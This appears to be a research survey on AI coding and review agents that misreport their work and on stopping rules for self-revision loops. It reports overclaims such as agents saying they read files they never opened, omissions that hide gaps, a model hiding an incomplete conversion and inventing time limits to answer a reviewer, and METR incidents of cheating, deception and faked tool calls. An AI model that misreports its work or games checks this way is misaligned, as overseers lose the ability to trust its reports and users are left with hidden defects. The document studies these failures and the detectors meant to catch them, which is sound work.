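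These labels don't depend on whether the work is correct. An agent that opens all 40 notes but overlooks a wrong number has left a defect, yet its claim to have opened them is true. The labels also don't require guessing the agent's intentions, so they are easier to apply than words like "lie".

### Reviews of files the agent never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured overclaims with five file-review tasks, called OverclaimBench. The agents had to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review a company's infrastructure settings (100), decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221), vet mathematical proofs (240), or plan a software team's next round of work (519). Each agent wrote a one-page brief, and the prompt asked it to state how it had scoped its review. The prompts did not encourage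 agents to cut corners or hide anything.

Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs.

In 774 of those runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file completely unread. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 409 were overclaims, 213 were omissions and 152 were admissions. Smyth and colleagues count overclaims and omissions as misleading, so 80.4% of these reports were misleading. That is about 55% of all runs (0.679 × 0.804).

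| | Incomplete reviews | Overclaim | Omission | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

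Grok 4.6 looks far more honest than Claude Fable 5 if only overclaims count, but no better if omissions count too.

In one extreme overclaim, Claude Sonnet 5 reported reading all 240 proofs in full after opening only one. The omissions were subtler. In one release check, GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but did not mention that it had opened only 136 of them. Claude Opus 5 honestly reported that it had read 74 proofs line by line, and called the unread ones the main gap in its findings.

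The test for reading a file was lenient, since a file counted as read if the model had seen one line that appears in no other file. Among the runs that passed this test for every file, 17.8% had seen less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6 Sol reported reading all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their text, and its report still counted as accurate. The true share of incomplete reviews is therefore probably higher than 67.9%.

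A program measured the reading, but a model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the reports on incomplete reviews into the three categories. It judged each report eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were between overclaim and omission, which doesn't affect the 80.4%. But Smyth and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. The omission verdicts are the most debatable, since a report that lists what it covered may not mislead a careful reader.

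The tasks were also deliberately demanding. Smyth and colleagues developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus, and smaller collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates come from long, tedious reviews and would probably be lower for a typical request.

### Does a false claim hide real defects?

The researchers planted one to four defects in each task, such as full card numbers stored in a database. Runs that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the defects, while runs that touched every file missed 32.4%. The false claims didn't cause the misses. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't.

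Runs with an admission missed even more of the defects, 76.8%, partly because many came from the proof review, where defects were hard to spot. But an admission warns the reader that defects may remain. Someone who reads that an agent checked all 221 files of a payments service has less reason to look again.

An agent can open a file without checking it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked it to sign off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change, and wrote that it had checked the argument line by line. A critic in a self-critique loop could make the same mistake with its own draft, and a log of opened files wouldn't reveal it.

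Splitting the work among several agents reduced the number of misleading reports because fewer reviews were left incomplete. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are extra copies that each handle part of a task. Requiring them reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Agents were less likely to disclose the gaps that remained, so the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. These figures imply that the number of misleading reports still fell, from about 276 to about 183.

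### False reports in ordinary coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used logs of everyday work that developers had agreed to share from public software projects. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict or don't support it. This is broader than an overclaim because it also includes wrong counts and unsupported explanations of a bug.

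To estimate how common such claims are, they drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where possible, and kept 435. One researcher checked every report against the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 57 reports had three or more. They didn't count a claim as unfaithful if the records were inconclusive, so the true share may be higher.

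In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated success. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. Another tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

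The 69.3% can't be applied to the 37.24%, because the collection includes only mistakes that a user noticed and the agent admitted. A user can easily notice a broken feature but may never notice a wrong explanation of why a feature works.

After a user challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded computer time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. False reports don't account for all of this, because the agent often also had to finish or repair the work, as it would have after an honest report of the same failure. But with an honest report, the user would not have had to discover the problem.

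### What METR and the AI companies count

AI companies have started to track false claims of completion. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards (documents describing a model's tests and risks) for its Claude 5 models include scores for such claims. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic also acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

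Other published figures on agent misbehaviour are not rates of false completion, though they are easy to misread that way. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* summarises the results: METR documented 44 incidents of agents exceeding their task, deceiving their operators or both, and found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks. A cheating rate differs from a false-completion rate because an agent can cheat and admit it, or overclaim without cheating.

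The 44 incidents are also not a sample. They were collected from public documents, private reports by companies and METR's own tests, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). The report's definition of deception includes erasing evidence and choosing methods less likely to be caught, as well as lying to users.

Anthropic describes its Mythos 5.1 model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Following such instructions is a different failure from misreporting its own work without being told to.

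In the nearest comparison, which Smyth and colleagues cite, Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 coding sessions. Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes they found, but this percentage doesn't show how many sessions contained an inaccurate self-report.

### Why would a model report work it hasn't done?

OverclaimBench builds on an explanation from Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt had used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long research and programming tasks, often without supervision.

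In one case, Opus 4.5 was supposed to convert a program to a style of code that can be interrupted while it runs. It wrote new versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones, and the existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it hadn't.

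Greenblatt calls this pattern **apparent-success-seeking**, in which a model acts to appear successful, possibly at the expense of doing well. The proposed cause is the scoring used in reinforcement learning. When a task is hard to check, the grader can't reliably tell finished work from work that only looks finished. Skipping the hardest part then saves effort and avoids a visible failure, while mentioning the gap could lower the score. Over many tasks, the model would learn to skip such parts without reporting it. On this account, the model acts from learned habits rather than a plan to deceive anyone.

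OpenAI's account offers some support for this. Smyth and colleagues note that the company blamed false claims by its 2025 model o3 on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. But the GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. Either the remedy was too narrow or bad grading is not the whole cause.

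Smyth and colleagues suggest another possible cause that doesn't require grading mistakes. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did the work it reported, every reward for finishing the work also rewarded reporting it as finished. The model could have learned only to report completion, and would later do so on more tedious tasks without finishing them. Better graders wouldn't fix this unless the training also included tasks that models tend to leave unfinished. OverclaimBench can't separate the two explanations because it tests models only after training.

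A simpler possibility is that the agent runs out of context. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before its context window filled up. That can't explain the results for the proprietary models in OverclaimBench, because every task fit in their context windows. The security audit took up only 3.5% of the smallest window, yet in one run Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files and reported reading the full source.

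Loose wording may explain some omissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "cross-checked" 240 proofs after opening 21, and a generous reader could take that to mean it had checked the index. Claude Opus 5's statement that it had read all 221 files, "not a sample", is harder to excuse because it had opened only 175. Even if every omission were excused, overclaims would still make up more than half of the reports on incomplete reviews.

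The model may also fail to notice that anything is missing. This seems to fit some of the coding sessions, such as the one where the agent pushed its work to the wrong place and needed several checks to find out. But it doesn't fit an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2026), which *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) describes and partly repeats. Huang's group, which is not the one that studied self-correction in 2023, gave GPT-5.5 a log in which a database query had never returned the results needed to answer the user's question.

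In 200 reports, GPT-5.5 never told the user that the answer had to wait for the missing data. When the researchers asked directly whether any data was missing, it identified the gap in every log. The question was a strong hint, and a model that always answered yes would have done as well. Still, together with Greenblatt's experience, the result suggests that models often have the information needed for an honest report but don't use it.

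Some researchers find this reassuring, since a model that admits the gap when asked is making little effort to hide it. Greenblatt agrees that the models don't seem to be pursuing a coherent hidden goal, but worries that the problem is worst where people are least able to check the work, as in much of AI safety research. Greenblatt's essay is based on personal experience with unusually hard tasks and gives no overall rate. It also includes Greenblatt's estimate of about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year. OverclaimBench tested newer models and still found misleading reports from all of them, but its tasks are different, so its results can't show whether that forecast was right.

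### Asking for honesty and for evidence

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to be honest. Rocchia tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 logs with a missing result and added "Be honest in your response" to some prompts. With this addition, the number of answers that ignored the missing result fell from 73 to 9. Most of the remaining answers mentioned the missing result as a caveat but still used the old data, and only eight told the user that the question couldn't be answered yet.

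Rocchia also asked for a structured record after the answer, with a section for anything unresolved. A model judge found the missing result mentioned in 29 of the 100 records, compared with 5 when the record had only a list of findings. But according to 71 of the records with the extra section, nothing was unresolved. In a second run, the gap appeared in 30 records, and in all 30 cases it had already appeared in the answer. This was one scenario, tested by the person who designed the record format, but it is a good reason not to treat a completed "open issues" field as a check.

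Yang and colleagues propose that reports give the evidence for each claim, so readers can see what the evidence covers. For the plugin, an honest report would state that it started in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in program, and that nobody had yet tested it with the real one. Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether such reports help people make better decisions.

The best evidence comes from a log that the agent can't edit. A program can compare a claim such as "I checked all 40 notes" with the list of opened files, without a model having to judge. But the log needs protection. Smyth and colleagues cite a METR investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls.

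### Detectors and reviewers

Many claims, such as "the page now supports infinite scrolling", are too complex to check by simply comparing them with a log. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to check these claims. It uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out each checkable claim in a report and compare it with the agent's earlier records, guided by the kinds of error found in the admitted claims. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

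On 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly drawn reports, the published percentages imply these counts:

| | Unfaithful claims caught | Unfaithful claims missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 |
| Simple request | 289 | 195 | 78 |

FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. For instance, it flagged a claim that a page had infinite scrolling when the page had a "Load more" button. In one false alarm, it flagged a claim about a file because the agent hadn't confirmed that the file existed, though an installation command normally creates it.

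These results may somewhat overstate the detector's performance, since Yang and colleagues warn that their labels could share errors with the detector. The comparison also doesn't show how much the list of error types contributed, because the two procedures differed in other ways. Unlike an author in a self-critique loop, the agents had no chance to adapt their reports to the detector.

Greenblatt's attempts to control Opus 4.5 illustrate that risk. An exit checklist helped a little, and a separate reviewer helped more, but the model responded to the reviewer's objections by citing time limits it had made up. Greenblatt then blocked it from stopping until it wrote a sentence stating that it had completed the checklist, and it sometimes wrote the sentence without completing the checklist. Confident write-ups could also fool the reviewers, who often missed cheating unless the prompt named the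 type to look for. Greenblatt estimates that measures designed for one project solved about 80% of one problem and about 50% of a related one, but they also slowed the work.

### Training a model to confess

A model may have little reason to report its own failures if the report counts against it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove that penalty. After the model answers, another message asks it for a confession, in which it lists every instruction it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

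A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that has cheated loses no reward by admitting it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labels its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but gets the counts wrong, then reports in its confession that it didn't meet the requirement.

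OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If it broke instructions in 80% of cases, it would have failed to confess about one violation in 18, but if it broke them in only 20%, it would have failed to confess more than one in five. The share of violations confessed is therefore more useful for deciding whether to rely on a confession.

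In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to give answers that scored well but were less accurate, while its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI attributes this to telling the truth usually being easier than inventing a consistent story with evidence. That may not hold for a model trained much longer against the same grader, and OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

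Most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions can therefore reveal requirements that the model skipped, but they help much less with defects it can't see, and unaided revision fails on those defects too.

Confession training changes the same weights that produce the model's ordinary answers, so it could in principle affect the quality of those answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its main task.

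## When should a loop be allowed to stop?

A loop can stop when the model reports that it has finished, after a fixed number of rounds, when the text stops changing, when an outside check passes, or when the budget runs out. Only an outside check tests the work against its requirements, and if the loop keeps revising afterward, it can still spoil work that already passed.

### Stopping without a check on the work

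A loop that stops when the model reports it is finished will also stop when that report is false, sometimes very early. In one run described in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), Qwen3.7-max was assigned a research project. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had written a hypothesis but no experiment code, and it announced that it was stopping. The models that Lee and colleagues tested on RefineBench also stopped with most of their answers still incomplete.

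Coding agents more often stop late. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step an agent took and later ran the benchmark's tests on each version. In successful runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct version by step 9 and then worked for 10 more steps. Most agents spent about half or more of their extra steps on checking. Some checking is necessary because agents don't have access to the benchmark's tests, which would show that the code is already correct.

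A fixed number of rounds is simple and makes the cost predictable. Hammar and colleagues had three small commercial models revise programs over ten rounds to make them faster and use less memory. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost rose by about the same amount every round. Their rule weighs the expected improvement from another round against its cost. Suppose a round costs one cent, roughly the price they measured for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the user values a rise in the score from 0 to 1 at 50 cents. Another round is then worth running if it should raise the score by more than 0.02 on average. Since the expected gain shrinks as the score rises, the loop can stop once the score passes a threshold. But this needs a trustworthy score, which Hammar and colleagues got by running the programs. Their loop also kept the best version so far, so a bad round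 cost money but couldn't make the result worse.

A loop that stops when the text settles needs no score. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 research abstracts ten times each. They called an abstract settled once two revisions in a row had each changed less than 2% of the text and altered its word count by less than 3%. All 50 settled, usually within the first few rounds. For ten of the abstracts, a Gemini model compared versions and preferred the final one every time.

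A text can stop changing while it still has defects, because a model stops editing when it detects nothing more to change. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) points out that two nearly identical responses can share the same omission. If the model doesn't detect that the tenants' note lacks a phone number, the final version will lack one too. Waiting for the text to stop changing may also keep a useless loop running, since models can go on rewording. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) describes repeated self-critique that changes the wording but barely affects the content.

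A budget limit is a sensible backstop, but agents often reach it when they should have asked for help. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents tasks with obstacles that only someone outside could remove, such as files they had no permission to edit. In 98.6% of runs, the agent gathered enough evidence to establish that it needed outside help, yet 33.5% of runs used up all 80 permitted steps. In a comparison of agents with and without a tool for handing the task to a person, the tool cut that share from 34.0% to 6.7%.

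Runs that are forced to stop need their own category, because the agent's final judgement is unknown. *CodeActionBench* (2026) therefore separates missing claims of success from wrong ones.

### Coverage, risk and sound completion

Any stopping rule that can reject work needs three measurements. **Coverage** is the share of all attempts that the loop accepts as finished. **Risk** is the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. **Sound completion** is the share of all attempts that are both accepted and correct, so

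sound completion = coverage × (1 − risk).

Suppose the property manager needs 100 notes. One loop accepts 80, of which 8 have a defect. Its coverage is 80%, its risk is 10% and its sound completion is 72%. A stricter loop accepts only 5, all of them correct. It does better on risk alone, because its risk is zero, but its sound completion is 5% and the manager has to deal with the other 95 notes herself.

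She might still prefer it if one wrong note could do serious harm. For most purposes, though, a low risk means little without the coverage, so the report should include both, along with the number of rounds.

### Correct programs that don't stay correct

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a loop isn't allowed to stop. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, revise each faulty Python function three times in a row, even if the first revision had fixed it. Thirty functions, six kinds of feedback and five random seeds gave 900 runs. A program counted as correct only if it passed the visible tests and two other sets of tests that weren't used in the feedback.

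In 150 of these runs, the model received a detailed test report on its current program before each revision:

| | After revision 1 | After revision 2 | After revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct now | 82.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Correct at some round | 82.0% | 84.7% | 85.3% |

The percentages imply that the second revision repaired 4 of the 27 programs that were still wrong and broke 26 of the 123 that were correct. Under the break-even condition, revision at those rates helps only when fewer than about 41% of the programs are already correct. In 24 of the 150 runs, the final program was wrong even though an earlier version had been correct.

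By contrast, when the model learned only whether its program had passed, the share of correct programs barely changed, from 70.0% after each of the first two revisions to 72.0% after the third. It also barely changed when the model got no feedback. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a second round is harmful in general. A loop allowed to stop would also have left many of the correct programs unchanged.

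Gao and colleagues then replayed all 900 runs under different stopping rules, so every rule was tested on the same programs. For each rule, they accepted the first revision that satisfied it and rejected the run if none of the three revisions did.

| Condition for stopping | Coverage | Risk | Sound completion | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model declares success | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% | 1.03 |
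| Model declares success and visible tests pass | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% | 1.55 |
| Extra tests pass | 78.8% | 0% | 78.8% | 1.52 |
| Larger model approves, extra tests pass and feedback is up to date | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% | 2.27 |

When the loop relied only on the model's judgment that its program was correct, it accepted 898 runs, of which 265 were wrong. Requiring the visible tests to pass prevented 248 of those wrong acceptances. In about 67 of the 248 cases, the loop went on to produce a correct program and accepted it. It rejected the rest. Sound completion therefore rose while coverage fell, and runs took about half a round longer on average.

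The zeros make the results look better than they are, because a program had to pass the extra tests to count as correct. The other figures are also uncertain, because they come from only 30 functions. The 95% interval for risk is 15% to 45% when the model declares success and 0% to 8% when the visible tests must also pass.

The strictest stopping rule was no riskier than the extra tests alone, but its rate of sound completion was less than half as high. Three of the six kinds of feedback were deliberately out of date or missing, which probably explains much of that loss.

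*Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) reports a similar contrast for models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. When Llama 3.2 had to revise every program for three rounds, each round broke more programs than it fixed. When the loop stopped revising a program once it passed the tests, the number of solved problems rose from 76 to 93 out of 164. However, these were the benchmark's own tests, so the check worked like an answer key.

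### When the agent writes or chooses the tests

A passing test is weaker evidence on real software. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 runs in which eight open models tried to fix bugs in existing projects. In about 30% of the runs where the agent's own tests had passed, the benchmark's hidden tests failed.

One stopping rule ended the loop once the agent's tests had passed twice with no change to the code in between. On 386 new runs, this rule cut the cost by 22.8% and lowered the share of bugs fixed by 1.0 percentage point. The uncertainty was too large to rule out a loss of more than two points, the limit set beforehand.

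What early stopping costs depends on what the agent would have done next. Yang and colleagues write the change in the share of bugs fixed as

ΔQ = −r × u × δ,

where r is the share of runs that the rule stops, u is the share of those in which the agent would later have changed its code, and δ is the net share of those changes that would have turned a wrong program into a right one. They ran Qwen3.6-27B in two agent frameworks. In one, it would have changed its code in 40% of the stopped runs, and stopping cost 2.8 points. In the other, it would have done so in only 10%, and stopping cost 0.3 points. The value of each change was about the same in both. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was negative, so stopping early actually raised the share of bugs fixed by 0.9 points.

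A developer can measure the first two quantities from ordinary logs, without hidden tests. If an agent almost never changes its code after its tests pass, stopping the loop at that point does almost no harm, even when the tests are poor.

Asking the agent whether to submit worked badly. At its first passing test, it agreed to submit in 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it chose to continue, its code already passed the hidden tests.

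### Old test reports that revive fixed bugs

A loop with good tests can still go wrong if it gives the reviser a report on the wrong version. One of Gao and colleagues' tasks was a function that encrypts text by moving each letter four places along the alphabet, and a faulty version moved letters 12 places. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B the corrected program with the old failure report, and in all five repeats the model changed the 4 back to 12. The report listed real inputs and the right expected outputs, but it presented the old failures as those of the current program.

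To measure this, they started from the same saved correct programs under each kind of feedback, with 135 revisions per condition:

| Feedback given with a correct program | Broken by Qwen2.5-7B | Broken by Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the current program | 5 | 4 |
| Old report on a faulty version | 12 | 34 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 2 | 17 |
| No feedback | 0 | 10 |

For the larger model, the old report raised the share of broken programs by 22.2 percentage points compared with the current one, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The smaller model's results were not significant. Neutral text also broke 17 of the larger model's programs, so irrelevant text in the prompt seems to cause part of the damage. Gao and colleagues supplied the old reports deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often real loops use an old report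 by mistake.

The smaller model broke five programs when it had a current report. Each time, it replied only that it was done, without any code, and the system treated the reply as a failed program. A loop can avoid this by giving the model separate options to keep the program, replace it, or hand the task to someone else.

The main remedy for outdated reports is to tie each one to a single version. When the system runs the tests, it computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the code), and it doesn't use the report if the current code has a different hash. The same applies to the tenants' note. A complaint about the first version shouldn't guide a revision of the third until someone has checked that it still holds.

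A second safeguard is to save the last version that passed and return to it whenever a revision fails. When Gao and colleagues applied the safeguards to the recorded revisions, fingerprints blocked all 46 breakages caused by old reports. Saved versions prevented all 19 of the smaller model's breakages, whatever the feedback, and 67 of the larger model's 69.

Finally, the system should rerun the checks on the exact version it is about to deliver. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026), a company's evaluation of its own commercial spreadsheet agent, Leni, describes a similar step. Leni allows at most two rounds of checking and repair, then recalculates every formula in the workbook. Its checking loop raised the share of tasks solved by 1.5 percentage points.

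### How much a saved version is worth

*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) notes that deciding when to stop and deciding which version to return are separate problems. A loop that runs too long does little harm to the result if it can still return its best version.

In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) found five runs in which a coding agent wrote exactly the reference solution and later destroyed it. Restoring the saved version recovered all five. But the researchers recognised the right version by comparing it with the reference, which a working agent doesn't have.

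The gain is smaller when the agent has to rely on its own tests. When an agent changed code that had passed its tests and never saw it pass again, Yang and colleagues submitted the last passing version instead. This raised the share of bugs fixed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Even always choosing the best version would have limited value on these benchmarks, since Cim and colleagues found that only 1% to 8% of runs that reached a correct version ended with a wrong one.

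The quality of a saved version also depends on the check that selected it. In one experiment in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, a loop that translates text into formal logic kept new versions only if its checking software rated them no worse. The third round still made some correct translations wrong and fixed no incorrect ones, so the share of correct translations fell from 64.0% to 63.0%.

### A trial that missed its target

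Replaying old runs can't show how a model would behave with the safeguards in place, because rejecting a revision changes the model's next input. Gao and colleagues therefore ran a new trial with 270 pairs of runs, half starting from correct programs and half from wrong ones. In the guarded runs, a revision replaced the current program only if it passed the extra tests, while in the other runs every readable revision replaced it.

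To succeed, the safeguards had to reduce the number of wrong programs accepted as finished and lower sound completion by no more than five points. The trial established neither. The unguarded loop accepted only one wrong program in 270 runs, which left almost no room for improvement. Sound completions fell from 219 to 211, a loss of 3.0 points, but the interval ran from a loss of 8.5 to a gain of 1.1 and so included losses above the five-point limit.

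The guarded loop broke none of its 135 correct programs, while the unguarded loop broke 13. But the guarded loop repaired only 93 of 135 wrong programs, compared with 100 for the unguarded loop. It may have repaired fewer because it discarded partial repairs that a later revision could have completed.

Experiments on larger projects were inconclusive. Gao and colleagues applied the safeguards to 24 real bugs from nine Python projects, using four models. Only 27 of 1,152 runs ended with an accepted repair, and nearly all runs with three of the models used up their permitted actions. With the fourth, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the guarded loop accepted six wrong repairs and the unguarded loop accepted none, because faulty code had passed the tests used to decide acceptance. Two further experiments varied the safeguards and the number of revisions allowed, and found no significant effects.

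The main reason to use fingerprints and saved versions is that they block specific failures. They are easy to add, but nobody has shown that they make a whole loop more reliable.

### A loop that ran 70 times

Large projects rarely have a single test that could end the loop, so the best record of progress may be a list of known problems. In *Harness-of-Harness*, Yan, Su and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol build a first-person shooter from a written product description. In each loop, one copy of the model planned a small addition, another wrote it, and a third tested a frozen copy of the game and recorded any problems. People intervened only to restore network or API access.

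After 70 loops, the game was playable, and 16 of the 81 issues the testers had recorded were still open. The number of open issues rose during the first 27 loops, as new features exposed new faults, and began to fall only late in the project. A rule that stopped the loop when that number rose would have ended the project far too soon.

Seventeen issues were reopened after a later change broke something the testers had already verified. Between 65 and 81 issues had been closed at least once, so 21% to 26% of closed issues were reopened. The list includes only problems noticed by the testers, which were copies of the model that wrote the game.

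More loops helped on benchmarks. Yan and colleagues compared versions on a set of 15 long software tasks by how often each beat the others. A single pass by GPT-5.5 won 27.3% of its comparisons, the version after nine loops won 76.0%, and the version after ten won 72.7%. The drop after the tenth loop could be chance, but their procedure always returns the last version, so it would return the tenth even if the ninth were better.

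The game project had no rule for finishing, and the researchers ended their analysis at 70 loops. A reasonable rule would require closing every essential issue and then retesting all closed issues on the version to be delivered, since so many had come back.

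## What can be measured when a requirement cannot be checked?

Stopping rules and saved versions help only if something can tell whether the work meets a requirement. For some requirements, no such check exists. The property manager could easily want five of these from her note to the tenants:

| Requirement | Why she can't check it | Possible substitute | How the substitute can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
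| The note is friendly | It is a matter of taste | Check for a greeting | A cold note can have a greeting |
| It leaves out nothing tenants need to know | Finding no omission doesn't prove there is none | Have two people look for omissions separately | Both may overlook the same things |
| Few tenants phone the office on Tuesday | The outcome lies in the future | Quiz test readers about the note | Test readers may read more carefully than tenants |
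| The writer thought about elderly tenants before drafting | The step leaves no record | Require a written account of the step | A model can write the account without taking the step |
| It includes the full 130-word safety notice and stays under 120 words | No note can do both | See if the model reports the conflict | A model that objects to every task would pass |

Some of these requirements can't be checked now but could be later. The manager could send the draft to half the flats, chosen at random, and the revision to the other half, then count the calls from each half on Tuesday. But a missing record usually can't be recovered. In their study of coding sessions, Yang and colleagues left 56 of 395 disputed claims unresolved because they couldn't tell from the logs what the agent had done.

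A checkable substitute for a requirement is a new requirement, so the results should report it under its own name. For example, if a report checks whether a note has a greeting because it can't check whether the note is friendly, it needs separate evidence that greetings indicate friendliness.

### Tests as a substitute for a maintainer's approval

Some of the best evidence on how far a substitute measure can differ from the real goal comes from software development. A maintainer, who decides which changes enter a project, wants code that works, follows the project's style and won't be hard to change later, but tests mostly check whether it works.

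METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the maintainers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of runs. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four. Apart from faults in the core function, the problems were about as common in submissions that passed the maintainers' tests as in those that failed, though four submissions are too few to establish much.

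METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a later, larger study. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, without being told who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The rates averaged 35 percentage points below the models' test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it.

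The adjustment corrects for maintainers rejecting good patches but not for their accepting bad ones. METR's example divides a raw rate of 34% by 68% to get 50%. If the maintainers also accepted one in ten unacceptable patches, the formula for correcting a judge's errors would give (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or about 41%. The 68% is also uncertain, since it comes from 47 patches and has a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%. Neither problem changes the main finding, because allowing for wrongly accepted patches would widen the gap, and dividing by 54% instead of 68% would still leave a gap of about 15 points.

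METR's study shows that a test score does not measure the share of patches that maintainers would accept. It found only weak evidence that acceptance also rises more slowly than test scores as models improve. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because each model submitted once without reviewer comments, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again.

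Approval is another substitute for checking a requirement directly. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents had made to speed up software. Of 30 changes that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the promised gain on the main workload, and nine had no significant effect or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the change had done anything. A loop can catch such tests with little extra work by running every new test on the draft as well as the revision.

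A substitute is harder to rely on in a loop because the reviser works to satisfy it. Among first drafts, notes with a greeting may well be friendlier, since a writer who adds one tends to take care over the rest. Once the reviser adds a greeting to every note, the greeting no longer distinguishes friendly notes from cold ones. The manager therefore has to test the substitute on revisions too, by checking whether readers prefer the notes with an added greeting to the original drafts.

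### Blind comparison and agreement

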